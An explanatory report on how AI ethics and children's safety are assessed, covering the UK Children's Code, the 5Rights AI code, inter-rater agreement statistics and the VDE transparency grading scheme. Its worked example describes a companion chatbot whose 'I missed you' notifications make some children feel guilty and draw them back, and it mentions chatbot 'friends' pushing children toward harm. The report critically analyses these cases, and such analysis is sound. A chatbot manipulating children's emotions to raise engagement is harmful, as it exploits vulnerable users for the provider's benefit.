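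The ICO's *Step 1*, which influences all the later steps, sorts the rights most relevant to data into three groups: self (such as wellbeing and identity), support (such as family bonds) and society (such as the needs of vulnerable groups). The ICO omits some articles of the convention for simplicity and tells assessors to add any that matter in their sector. An assessor who includes freedom of association may see a benefit in a chat feature that someone thinking only of exploitation would consider dangerous.

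The ICO's *Assessing likelihood and magnitude of impacts* suggests judging likelihood from sources such as consultation with children, academic research, complaints and outside audits. It warns that complaints reveal little about harms children cannot see, such as those from algorithms. Severity is harder to settle with evidence. The code lists harms such as grooming, compulsive use and poor sleep, but provides no common scale for comparing them. It treats a risk as high if some harm is very likely, or if serious harm is possible but less likely. Calling a harm "serious" can therefore have legal consequences, because a company that cannot reduce a high risk must consult the regulator before it processes children's data.

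The regulator says it is not an expert on children's health and leaves part of this judgement to others. It treats any tangible chance of breaching recognised standards on children's wellbeing as intolerable. But the outside advice is incomplete. The UK's Chief Medical Officers called for more research on features that keep children online, such as reward loops, autoplay and notifications, and for a precautionary approach in the meantime.

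Protection can also conflict with a child's freedom. An alert that tells parents about a worrying message may keep a child safe, but it reveals a private conversation. The ICO requires a clear sign whenever parents are monitoring, and wants services to tell parents about the child's right to privacy. It does not say when monitoring is justified. *Balancing the autonomy and protection of children* criticises the regulator for relying on companies to judge whether a child is competent to exercise data rights, a judgement those companies may benefit from.

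### A 13-year-old and a 17-year-old

The code divides childhood into five bands: 0–5, 6–9, 10–12, 13–15 and 16–17. Services may use other groupings if they can justify them. The ICO says that children aged 13 to 15 seek independence and acceptance by their peers, compare themselves unfavourably with others, and sometimes overestimate how well they can cope with online risks. By 16 or 17 many have sound online skills and coping strategies, but they may still act impulsively and respond strongly to rewards.

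The recommended protections differ less than these descriptions suggest. Both groups should have high privacy by default, explanations of risk, and tools for taking breaks. If a 13-year-old tries to weaken a privacy setting, the service should suggest asking a parent or another trusted adult. A 17-year-old may instead consult another trusted source. For the younger group only, the regulator's advice on nudges adds that services should consider "further interventions depending on the risks". Assessors must decide when such interventions are needed and what form they should take.

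By law, a service that relies on consent to process a child's data needs a parent's permission until the child turns 13. After that, the child can consent alone. Many 13-year-olds therefore decide without a parent, at an age when the regulator says children may misjudge risks.

### TikTok, Twitch and YouTube Kids

In *Age Appropriate Design*, Franqueira, Annor and Kafali (2022) assessed three platforms against the code, in what they describe as the first such analysis. They used the January 2020 text, which platforms did not yet have to follow. They left out the standard on connected toys, which was irrelevant, and the one on impact assessments, whose steps they used as their method. For the other thirteen standards, they read each platform's policies and help pages, and opened accounts where the documents were unclear.

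They found the code's instructions clear on transparency, default settings, profiling and nudges, but found that its requirements on parental controls, the reporting of inappropriate content and the handling of sensitive data needed more detail. They concluded that assessing compliance "becomes subjective" when criteria do not produce clear requirements.

Under best interests, the assessors did not apply the same indicators to each platform. They noted that TikTok and YouTube Kids let parents limit screen time. For Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, they looked instead at content that might affect children's wellbeing and at commercial features, including Amazon advertisements that users could not turn off. All of these facts bear on children's interests, but a reader cannot use them to rank the three platforms.

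The assessors also had to choose which standard a finding belonged under. They recorded Twitch's prompts to buy "Bits", paid stickers that earn money for streamers, under the nudge techniques standard. But that standard concerns nudges to give up data or privacy, so a stricter reader might have considered the prompts under the best interests standard, as commercial exploitation.

The paper's summary lists features under each standard without stating whether each platform passes or fails. One author led the analysis, and all three discussed and validated the findings. The paper reports no separate second assessment and no measure of agreement, so readers cannot tell how often the three would have agreed working independently.

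At least one discrepancy remained after the discussion. According to the text, Twitch's setting to block private messages from strangers was off by default, but according to the summary table, such messages were blocked. A second assessor who checked the setting independently would probably have noticed the discrepancy.

Children and Screens' *UK Age Appropriate Design Code Assessment* (2024) counts 91 changes at six large platforms and products, including YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, and attributes them to the code. The count relies on the companies' own announcements. It suggests that the companies responded to the code, but not that the resulting designs conform to it.

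### When the service is an AI system

Unlike a settings page, which looks much the same to every new user, a chatbot writes different replies for each child. Assessors therefore have to sample conversations, and their verdict depends partly on which ones they choose. The Children's Code may also not cover harmful advice that a chatbot would give to anyone, because the Code concerns the use of personal data.

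The British children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation published its *Children & AI Design Code* in March 2025. The code covers the whole system and builds on the Alan Turing Institute's 2023 review of international frameworks on children and AI, which found a regulatory gap and called for practical application. It is voluntary and applies to any AI system that affects children, even if only through its training data or through decisions that adults make with it.

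Under this code, a system must be developmentally appropriate, lawful, safe, fair, reliable, transparent and accountable. It must also provide redress and uphold children's rights. Developers check these nine criteria from the first plans until they retire the system. They can use simulated child users to test how the system treats children without exposing real children to harm.

Early on, developers have to state precisely what the system is for, so that assessors all judge the same purpose. In one of the code's examples, an education department wants to track pupils with electronic fobs, supposedly to save teachers from taking the register. It also plans to predict pupils' attainment from the data and identify those at high risk of disciplinary problems. The 5Rights Foundation advises the department to include every intended use in its statement before assessing anything, and to consider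 dropping the predictions.

The criteria remain broad. "Fair" means producing outcomes that are just and equitable for children, and "safe" means not creating or amplifying risks to their wellbeing. Almost any chatbot would fail the safety criterion if it were read literally. An assessor who reads it less strictly has to decide which risks are tolerable, as they do under the Children's Code.

The charity also leaves open whether an assessor should judge a design against a "typical" 16-year-old, since some are much less mature. It suggests that the answer may depend on whether the product reaches a handful of 16-year-olds or tens of millions. The company's executives make the final decision.

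The charity's code lists "capture" as a risk. This includes designs that hold a child's attention, as well as relationships with machines that may displace those with friends and family. The code says that chatbot "friends" can inspire trust but may reinforce negative feelings and, in some cases, push children towards harm. The code also requires developers to plan how to retire a system and give children enough notice, which for a companion chatbot would mean preparing a child to lose it.

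### One companion chatbot, two verdicts

Suppose a company offers a companion chatbot to anyone aged 13 or over. It remembers what users tell it, including their worries and their friends' names, and uses this in later conversations. Memory is on by default, though users can inspect it, delete it or turn it off. At sign-up the app asks whether to allow notifications, with equally prominent buttons for yes and no. If a user who allowed notifications stays away for 24 hours, the app sends one message, "I missed you", with a mute button. It sends nothing at night.

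The company tests the product for four weeks on 1,000 users who allow notifications, 600 of them aged 13 to 15 and 400 aged 16 or 17. Afterwards, 460 say the chatbot helped them when they felt lonely. 88 users also say the messages made them feel guilty for staying away, including 72 of the younger users (12%) and 16 of the older ones (4%). Users opened the app within an hour of receiving 30% of the messages. The long-term effects are unknown.

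Two careful assessors, Ruth and Owen, accept all these facts. Ruth concludes that the design is not appropriate for 13-year-olds, and Owen concludes that it is. They disagree on seven points.

An assessor must decide whether memory is essential to the chatbot. Ruth and Owen both regard its use of remembered worries as profiling, which, under the Children's Code, should be off by default unless the service cannot work without it. Ruth says that memory should be off because a chatbot can hold a conversation without remembering last week's. Owen says that the child asked for a companion, and a chatbot that forgets everything is not one. The ICO wants the exception read narrowly, which favours Ruth. But the answer depends on the description of the service, which the company wrote.

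An assessor must decide whether the message is a forbidden nudge. In its draft, *Age appropriate design code for public consultation*, the ICO told services not to nudge children to "extend their use". The final code omits those words, so Owen thinks the nudge standard allows the message. Ruth replies that every conversation gives the company more personal data, so the message encourages children to provide data they would otherwise have kept. Owen's reading fits the drafting history better.

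**An assessor must decide whether the safeguards are enough.** Owen still has to address the profiling standard, which lists "timed notifications that respond to inactivity" as something that may harm children and requires suitable protective measures where profiling is involved. Owen thinks the mute button, the limit of one message and the silence at night are sufficient, and points out that after 70% of the messages, users did not open the app within an hour. Ruth thinks 30% is a strong response to a message that plays on guilt, and that only removing the message would protect children who find it hard to ignore.

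An assessor must decide which children to count. Suppose two assessors, Owen and Ruth, would both fail a message that makes at least 10% of users feel guilty. The message passes when Owen counts all users (8.8%) but fails when Ruth counts only those aged 13 to 15 (12%). The regulator notes in its guidance that a risk may be high for some ages and lower for others, which supports Ruth's approach. By the same test, the message would pass for 16- and 17-year-olds. Ruth must also decide whether to divide the younger group further, because an average for ages 13 to 15 could hide a higher rate among 13-year-olds.

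The assessor must decide **how serious the guilt is**. Owen considers it mild and ordinary because human friends also say they missed each other. Ruth thinks it may be an early sign of compulsive use. She adds that a friend who says this usually means it, whereas the app sends the message automatically to everyone who has been away for a day. If she is right that the harm could be serious, the risk might be high even if the probability is fairly low.

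When long-term evidence is lacking, the Children's Code calls for precaution where an official body has formally recommended it. Ruth relies on the Chief Medical Officers' advice to remove "addictive capabilities" from technology. Owen objects that this advice concerned screen-based activities in general and that nobody has shown the chatbot to be addictive. Ruth's case is stronger for notifications than for memory, because the regulator discusses notifications alongside that advice but does not mention memory there.

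**How to weigh comfort against guilt.** Owen compares the 460 users who felt helped with the 88 who felt guilty. But the ICO asks assessors to balance risks and benefits for each element of a service separately, and the 460 were judging the whole chatbot. The company could measure the effect of the messages by running another trial in which only half the users receive them. Even if it found that the messages made 20 more users in every 1,000 feel less lonely and 88 more feel guilty, Owen might still think that relieving one child's loneliness justifies making about four others feel guilty, and Ruth might still disagree.

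## How is agreement between assessors measured, and how much is there?

Ruth and Owen disagreed about a single chatbot. Researchers usually summarize how often assessors disagree over many cases with one number, called an agreement statistic. Several are in use, and the same answers can show good agreement on one and poor agreement on another.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of cases where two assessors give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two assessors who each passed nine systems in ten at random would agree on 82% of them. Both would pass 81% of the systems (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

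In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic that subtracts this expected agreement:

Cohen's kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is calculated from each assessor's pass rate, as in the example of random passes. The numerator is how much the assessors' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Kappa is therefore 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

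### When most systems pass

Suppose two assessors judge the same 100 AI systems and agree on 84 of them. The table compares a batch in which most systems pass with one in which half pass.

| | Most systems pass | Half the systems pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both assessors pass the system | 80 | 42 |
| Both fail it | 4 | 42 |
| Only the first passes it | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second passes it | 8 | 8 |
| Percentage agreement | 84% | 84% |
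| Each assessor's pass rate | 88% | 50% |
| Expected agreement | 78.9% | 50% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.24** | **0.68** |

In the first batch, expected agreement is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.789, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or 0.24. In the second batch, expected agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.68. The assessors disagreed 16 times in each batch, but kappa is lower in the first because assessors agree by chance much more often when nearly everything passes.

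Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Following a 1990 account by Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti, Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) give a more extreme case in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. Two raters both answer positively in 90 of 100 cases and disagree on the other ten, with each rater giving the positive answer in five of them. They agree 90% of the time, yet kappa is −0.05. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the problem tends to appear once one answer accounts for more than 60% of cases. In ethics certification, the share of passes could easily exceed that, since companies have little reason to apply before they expect to pass.

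The low kappa in the first batch reflects a disagreement that applicants would notice. The second assessor passed 8 of the 12 systems that the first had failed, compared with 8 of 50 in the second batch. Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement on positive and negative answers separately. For each answer, the usual formula divides twice the number of systems on which both assessors gave that answer by the total number of times they gave it. The first pair's agreement is then 91% on passes and 33% on fails, while the second pair's is 84% on both. The figure for fails is more useful to people who rely on a scheme to catch bad systems.

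The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative to kappa, called AC1, that estimates chance agreement differently. When there are two possible answers, the estimate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average pass rate. It shrinks when most systems pass, whereas Cohen's estimate grows. In the example, AC1 is 0.80 for the first batch and 0.68 for the second, so the batch with the lower kappa has the higher AC1.

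Real data can produce the same reversal. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms taken from human and AI reviews of scientific papers. A second scientist independently judged 908 of the criticisms. The questions ranged from fairly factual to openly evaluative, though the subject was not ethics.

| Question about the criticism | Percentage agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
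|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? (yes or no) | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? (yes or no) | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The scientists agreed most about significance when agreement was measured by kappa, but least when it was measured by percentage agreement or AC1. Percentage agreement was lower partly because significance had a third answer option, which makes chance matches less likely. Kim and colleagues relied mainly on AC1 because most of the answers to the yes-or-no questions were the same.

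Kappa can also rise when assessors differ in strictness. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare two pairs of raters, each agreeing on 60 cases out of 100. In the first pair, one rater says yes to 60 cases and the other to 70, and kappa is 0.13. In the second, one says yes to 60 and the other to 30, and kappa is 0.26 because the larger difference in strictness lowers the agreement expected by chance. Readers can spot this only if researchers publish the counts as well as kappa.

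### More than two assessors, and scores instead of verdicts

Cohen's kappa compares two assessors, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups by counting the pairs who agree. If three of four assessors pass a system and the fourth fails it, three of the six pairs agree, so agreement on that system is 50%. Researchers average this figure over all the systems and correct for chance with the same formula, using the overall share of each answer to estimate chance agreement. Fleiss' kappa treats all disagreements as equal, so on a five-point scale, scores of 4 and 5 count as much as scores of 1 and 5.

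Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones, and it works with any number of assessors, even if some answers are missing. However, it does not distinguish an assessor who is always stricter from one who is erratic, as Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) point out in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

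The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for scores. In the version that measures how closely single assessors' scores match, it is:

ICC = variation between cases / (variation between cases + variation between assessors + remaining variation)

An ICC of 0.3 means that 30% of the variation in scores comes from differences between the cases, and the rest from differences between assessors and unexplained error. Another version of the ICC, for the average of several assessors' scores, is normally higher.

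A researcher must also choose whether to measure consistency or exact agreement. Suppose one assessor gives three chatbots scores of 3, 4 and 5, and another gives them 2, 3 and 4. The second assessor always scores one point lower, so percentage agreement is zero, but the ICC is 1 for consistency and 0.67 for exact agreement. Consistency is enough for a buyer who wants the best of the three, but exact agreement matters when there is a pass mark. If the pass mark is 4, the first assessor passes two chatbots and the second passes only one. A real study needs far more than three cases, and Geijer and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 30 cases and three raters.

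| Statistic | When it fits | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two assessors choosing between categories | Includes lucky agreement |
| Cohen's kappa | Two assessors choosing between categories | Falls when one answer dominates |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more assessors, unordered categories, no missing answers | Falls when one answer dominates |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more assessors, any kind of scale, missing answers allowed | Mixes steady bias with random error |
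| ICC | Several assessors giving scores | Means little unless researchers state the version |

According to *Measuring agreement among several raters*, the kappa paradox affects all kappa-like measures, so switching from Cohen's kappa to a statistic for more than two assessors does not avoid it. The ICC has a similar weakness. When the cases are much alike, there is little real variation to detect, so the ICC can be low even if the assessors' scores are close.

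### What counts as "moderate" agreement

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, using bands that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". On this scale, the pair who assessed mostly passing systems shows fair agreement and the other pair substantial agreement, although each pair agreed on 84 systems out of 100. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of agreement about broken shoulders, uses the bands but acknowledges that they are arbitrary.

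Conventions for interpreting scores differ between statistics. A value of 0.525 is "moderate" for kappa on Landis and Koch's scale and "fair" for an ICC on Cicchetti's 1994 scale. For alpha, Krippendorff advised against drawing conclusions from data that score below 0.67. The same ratings can also get different labels depending on the statistic used. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which used diagnoses of personality disorders, agreement in one set of ratings was "moderate" by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.757). Geijer and colleagues consider it a mistake to apply Landis and Koch's scale to AC1.

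How much agreement is enough depends on what people will do with the assessment, as *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* explains. A kappa of 0.5 might be tolerable in a first screening that sends doubtful products to a second assessor, but it would be alarming if each assessor could ban a product alone.

### Psychiatrists rating chatbot replies

Mental health is a demanding test of agreement because the assessors are highly trained and a bad AI reply can contribute to a death. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote fictional messages from users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models each produced 90 replies.

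Three certified psychiatrists then scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Two safety factors covered the severity and likelihood of any harm. The other six were correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical encouragement, and boundaries (how clearly the reply conveys the limits of an AI). The rubric described each score in words. Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing it together, scoring practice examples and discussing where their scores differed.

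The ICC for a single psychiatrist, pooled over all factors, was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies. The ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the pooled ICC to 0.525, though the average may not match any psychiatrist's actual opinion.

The boundaries factor best shows where the disagreement came from. One psychiatrist, Expert C, scored 332 of the 360 replies as 2, while Expert A spread the same replies over 3, 4 and 5. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Expert A scored as 4. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203, which means agreement was worse than chance.

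In interviews afterwards, Expert C said they gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Both could see whether a reply contained a reminder, but they disagreed about whether a good reply needs one, and the rubric left this open.

The psychiatrists also said they prioritised different things when judging the replies as a whole. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and never try again. Expert C stressed that a reply suited to one cultural community might be wrong for another. None of them knew who the user was, and Expert B said each rater might be imagining a different person.

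Assessors disagreed most on some of the most serious cases. Jafari and colleagues measured the average distance between a reply's scores and their mean. It was 0.602 points for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for those that might support suicidal thoughts, and 0.566 for self-harm, but 0.461 for ADHD. The paper's text emphasizes suicide and self-harm, although its figures are marginally higher for hallucinations. The difference of 0.137 points between suicide and ADHD (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256) is probably real, but it is small on a five-point scale.

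Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. The evidence for this is strong on boundaries and weaker elsewhere. Nobody scored the same reply twice, so the study can't show how often the psychiatrists would have disagreed with themselves. The harm scores are also hard to interpret, because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor but treats Expert C's averages of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood as signs that this psychiatrist saw more danger than the others. If 5 meant the least harm, Expert C was the most lenient on harm and the strictest on boundaries, which fits less well with a single demanding philosophy. Either way, averages so close to the end of the scale leave little variation for an ICC to measure.

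Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met in person. In trials of the diagnostic manual DSM-5, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. So some of the disagreement about chatbots probably comes from psychiatry itself.

### Parents judging what is safe for children

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 prompts for testing whether language models recognise risks to children. In some prompts a child confides in the model, and in others someone seeks help to deceive or isolate a child. A panel of 30 parents judged, as parents and without formal policy criteria, whether the models' responses were acceptable. The study therefore shows roughly how much agreement an open standard produces on its own.

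For 30 of the prompts, a second parent independently repeated the work. The two parents agreed on 78.0% of the verdicts, and kappa was 0.525. These figures imply that about 54% agreement would be expected by chance, so the parents used both answers fairly often and the kappa paradox had little effect. In the example with 100 systems, the assessors who passed most of them agreed more often than these parents did, but their kappa was less than half as high.

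Parents also compared pairs of responses to the same prompt and chose the better one or called a tie. Two parents gave different answers for 35 of 120 pairs (29.2%). In 14 of these, one parent called a tie and the other chose a winner. In the other 21, they chose opposite winners. Differences in strictness alone don't explain these opposite choices, because a stricter parent and a more lenient one could still rank two responses the same way.

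Thirty prompts is a small sample. If each prompt gave one independent verdict, a rough 95% confidence interval for kappa would run from about 0.2 to 0.85. The parents must have judged more than one response to some prompts, since 78.0% of 30 is not a whole number, and the extra judgments would narrow the interval somewhat.

The agreement figures also leave out the questions on which Ruth and Owen disagreed. A single clinical psychologist judged the responses about emotional dependence, chatbots as therapists and serious mental illness. The psychologist may have been the right expert for these subjects, but calculating inter-rater reliability requires at least two raters.

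### Experts reading the EU AI Act

Legal texts are more precise than "acceptable to a parent", and the people who sort them can take their time. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) divided the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 separate requirements. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research then sorted them into three categories: those that address a risk specific to AI, those that require a process, and those that require documents. Raters chose a main category for each requirement and could add a second. For example, a provider must establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system, which requires both a process and documents.

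Fleiss' kappa for the main category was 0.69. By category, it was 0.73 for documentation, 0.66 for processes and 0.61 for AI-specific risks, where raters needed the most knowledge of the field. Cohen's kappa for individual pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. At least one rater saw an AI-specific risk in 44 requirements, but a vote weighted by the raters' confidence put only 27 in that category.

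These figures probably overstate the method's reliability. The raters first practised on 21 of the 87 requirements, revising their instructions until kappa reached 0.61 in every category. They then classified all 87, about a quarter of which they had already discussed. All four worked at the same institution and had similar professional backgrounds, which Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge may explain their consistency. The raters were also classifying legal requirements, which is easier than deciding whether a product complies with them.

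In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked five AI ethics experts to give the risk level of two open-source systems under the Act. All five classified a tool that ranks job applicants' résumés as high risk. The other system marks out structures in medical scans and predicts body statistics from them. Three experts called it high risk, one called it prohibited, and one could not tell, so only three of the ten possible pairs of experts agreed on it.

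The difference between those answers is large, because a company may sell a high-risk system that meets the Act's requirements but may not sell a prohibited one. The proposed risk level was based on the Act's rule on biometric categorisation (sorting people by bodily data), but two of the experts commented that the system's documentation did not support applying that rule. Better documentation might therefore have reduced the disagreement.

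Two systems are too few to show how often experts disagree, and the researchers chose one of them, the scanning system, because its classification was open to dispute. None of the experts were lawyers. They also saw that a software tool had proposed "high risk" for both systems, which may have made their answers more similar.

The same five experts scored 37 requirements that the tool had written for the two systems. On correctness, 91% of expert pairs agreed on whether a requirement scored at least 4, yet Krippendorff's alpha was −0.13. Almost all the scores were 4 or 5, and alpha can be low when scores vary this little, even if they are close. One expert gave every requirement a 5, while two gave mostly 4s. The experts also disagreed substantively on a few requirements. For two that were based on optional or conditional provisions, one expert gave a 2 because the word "must" created a duty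 that the law did not state. Another gave both a 5 and wrote that one was "correctly framed as optional".

A sixth expert returned only part of the work, and Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues left those answers out of the main results. This expert scored 9 of 17 requirements below 4 for clarity, while each of the other five scored at most one below 4.

### How far the studies can be compared

Assessors can reach much higher agreement when the task is narrow. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had two trained coders score what 11 AI benchmarks measure, based on their documentation. The coders used written anchors to score each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 on eight dimensions, and had to support every score above 0 with a quotation. They agreed on 92% of the 88 scores, with a kappa of 0.85.

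| Study | Assessors | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 360 chatbot replies, scored on eight factors | ICC 0.269 |
| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | Pairs of parents | Responses to 30 prompts | 78.0%, Cohen's kappa 0.525 |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | 4 AI engineers and researchers | 87 legal requirements | Fleiss' kappa 0.69 |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | 2 trained coders | 11 benchmarks, scored on eight dimensions | 92%, Cohen's kappa 0.85 |
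| Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues | 5 AI ethics experts | Risk level of 2 systems | All pairs agreed on one system, 3 of 10 on the other |

The figures in the table can't be used to rank the groups of assessors, because the groups used different statistics and scales. Geijer and colleagues warn that even kappa values are not reliably comparable between studies. Comparisons within a study are safer because the same people worked under the same rules. The raters of the AI Act agreed less about AI-specific risks than about documentation. The benchmark coders' kappa fell to 0.577 when they had to decide whether a benchmark measures how a model handles unclear requests or only touches on it. The scientists gave the same answer less often on whether a criticism was significant than on whether it was correct, though kappa does not show this difference. These results modestly support the idea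 that people agree less when a question leaves more to their judgement.

The psychiatrists are a partial exception. They agreed least on boundaries, although that factor includes behavior that is easy to observe, such as explicitly reminding users that they are talking to an AI. They agreed most on active listening, which sounds vaguer. Using observable behavior as a criterion improves agreement only if assessors also agree on how that behavior should affect the rating.

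The number of assessors limits these studies more than the number of cases. The 95% confidence interval around the psychiatrists' ICC is narrow (0.245 to 0.293), so the same three people would probably disagree about as much on another 360 replies. But all three trained in the United States, and replacing Expert C alone could change the result considerably. Most of the other groups were equally small, and several were convenience samples from one workplace or the researchers' own contacts.

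None of the five studies had independent certifiers assess the same complete product against a full set of ethical criteria. The work on risk levels comes closest, but assigning a risk level is done before checking whether a system meets the requirements for that level. The assessment of TikTok, Twitch and YouTube Kids against the Children's Code covered whole services but did not measure agreement.

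Agreement in actual enforcement can be roughly estimated from New York's hiring law. Among 32 companies, the State Comptroller's auditors found 17 possible violations where the city's department had found one. If each violation concerned a different company, and the department's case was among the 17, the two bodies agreed on 16 of the 32 companies. Kappa would then be about 0.06, barely better than chance. However, this was not a blind test, because the auditors were reviewing the department's work.

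Even if assessors usually agreed on each criterion, they could still disagree about a complete product. If two assessors agree on each of ten criteria 92% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will give identical answers on all ten for only 43% of products (0.92 to the tenth power). If a product must meet every criterion to pass, a single disagreement can reverse the verdict.

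A reliable test of agreement would need many products. If two assessors each rated 100 products and answered like the first pair in the example, passing 88 each, their kappa would be 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.6. The certifier would have to pay for 200 full assessments and still might not know whether its assessors agreed more often than they would by chance.

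## How are values broken down into criteria, indicators and evidence?

If assessors disagree because each reads a principle differently, one remedy is to write down in advance which facts earn which score. In slides for a summer school, Hallensleben (2023), who led a German standards project on AI ethics, listed three ways to make ethics measurable. An organisation can set explicit ethical rules, for example that a child matters more than an old person. It can describe each product in a standard form, such as an A for privacy and a D for transparency. Or it can regulate only the processes companies use to build and run their products. Two of the most detailed schemes, VDE SPEC 90012 and IEEE CertifAIEd, avoid explicit ethical rules and combine facts about the product with facts about the process.

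### The VCIO model and its standard

The AI Ethics Impact Group's 2020 VCIO model breaks values (principles) down into criteria, indicators and observables. The group borrowed an example from the philosopher Christoph Hubig to show why each level needs its own argument. People around a lake all value water quality, but those who drink from the lake and those who fish in it use different criteria. Both can use the phosphate level as an indicator. A low level is good for drinking water but bad for the fish, so even a perfect measurement doesn't determine whether the water is good.

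The group described its tables as a work in progress. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, turned them into a standard, VDE SPEC 90012, for VDE, the German association of electrical engineers. The standard keeps the group's idea of an energy label and grades each value from A to G (VDE, 2022). VDE still offers it as a way to verify when AI deserves trust.

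The standard covers five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Environmental sustainability had its own grade in the 2020 proposal and is now part of fairness. The standard divides the five values into 15 criteria and 53 indicators, each with observables that describe what earns a particular grade.

Transparency has four criteria: "Documentation of data sets", "Documentation about the AI systems operation", "Intelligibility" and "Accessibility (outside of relevant authorities)". Intelligibility in turn has four indicators, one of which concerns the degree of explainability. Its observables are:

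| Grade | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| A | An interface gives details of the system and its decisions, and people can follow the system's whole logic |
| B | The same interface, but people can follow only the reasons for a particular output |
| C | The interface shows the most relevant features and roughly how they interact |
| D | Explanations exist, but only experts can use them, and only after the event |
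| E | Experts must first adapt the method of explanation to the model |
| F | "The model is only theoretically comprehensible" |
| G | "There are no known modes of interpretability" |

Not every indicator has seven observables. Compliance with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, earns either an A or a G.

With such a table, an assessor no longer has to decide how good an explanation must be to earn a B, because the drafters have already decided. Their ranking is open to argument. For example, an applicant rejected by a hiring tool may care much more about the reasons for her own rejection (grade B) than about the logic of the whole system (grade A).

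### Computing a grade

Each grade has a score, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G, so low scores are good. Assessors first combine the indicators into a score for each criterion, then the criteria into a score for the value:

criterion score = sum of its indicator scores / number of indicators applied, rounded

value score = sum of its criterion scores / number of criteria, rounded

Most indicators are score indicators, whose grades are averaged. A negative anchor indicator is a necessary condition, so a G on it gives the whole criterion a G. A positive anchor indicator is a sufficient condition, so an A on it gives the whole criterion an A. Any other grade on an anchor indicator counts toward the average. These anchors are rules for combining grades, unlike the anchors in a rubric, which describe what each score means. Assessors can leave out a skippable indicator that does not apply to the product,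 such as one on human takeover for a system that no human operates, and average the remaining indicators.

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants, and an assessor makes these findings about its transparency:

| Criterion | Indicator | Finding | Grade and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation of data sets | Origin of the data | Structured datasheets with some details missing | B (1) |
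| | Characteristics of the data | Structured record, but no search for proxies (data that could stand in for ethnicity, for example) | C (2) |
| Documentation of operation | Characteristics of the AI system | Complete, and open to relevant stakeholders | A (0) |
| | Characteristics of the application | Only hardware and training method | B (1) |
| Intelligibility | Choice of model | Company published a comparison, but did not use the most intelligible model | B (1) |
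| | Degree of explainability | Only experts can use the explanations, after the event | D (3) |
| | Interface for users | Company designed it without recruiters' participation | C (2) |
| | Explanations for affected people | None suited to applicants | G (6) |
| Accessibility | Access to the system | Only the competent authorities | D (3) |
| | Access to the data sets | Only the competent authorities | D (3) |
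| | Access to the documentation | Authorities and employers, under a non-disclosure agreement | C (2) |
| | Which data attributes produced an output | Nobody outside the company can see | F (5) |

The average for the data sets is 1.5, which rounds to 2, a C. For operation it is 0.5, which rounds to 1, a B. Intelligibility averages 3 and accessibility 3.25, so both get a D. The value score is (2 + 1 + 3 + 3) / 4, or 2.25, which rounds to 2. The tool therefore gets a C for transparency, the third-best of seven grades, even though rejected applicants receive no explanation suited to them and cannot find out which data the tool used.

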